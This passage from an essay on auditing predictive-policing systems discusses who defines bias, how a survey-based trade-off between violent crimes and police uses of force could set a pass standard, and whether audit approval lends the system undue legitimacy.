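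People also disagree about what counts as bias. One community organiser asked Ziosi and Pruss, "who's the judge?" Auditors can partly answer this by publishing several measures and letting residents help choose them. Ugwudike wants affected groups to help design such systems and choose the theory behind them. But Harbour's residents may disagree among themselves, since some will have been burgled and others will have sons whom police keep stopping.

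There is also no agreed standard for passing an audit. *The Value of Policing* (Holz, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure one relevant trade-off with a survey, and found that people would accept four more violent crimes in return for one fewer use of force by police. By that standard, patrols that prevented 30 violent crimes but led to 10 more uses of force would fail, because people would accept up to 40 more violent crimes to avoid those 10 uses of force. A city would need a different figure for burglary, and an average can hide large differences between people who fear crime most and people who fear the police most. Auditors can ask the council to set its limits before the trial, which at least stops officials from choosing a standard that the results already meet.

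The objection that approval lends legitimacy is the hardest to answer. Residents would find it much harder to oppose a system that had passed nine checks than one that had passed a single fairness test, and the Chicago officer's comments suggest that some police would advertise the result. Auditors could refuse to issue a general certificate, publish the result of each check separately, and make every approval expire after a year. These precautions would limit what police could claim, but they would not satisfy critics who want a ban, because even a perfect score would not change the segregation behind Harbour's crime figures.
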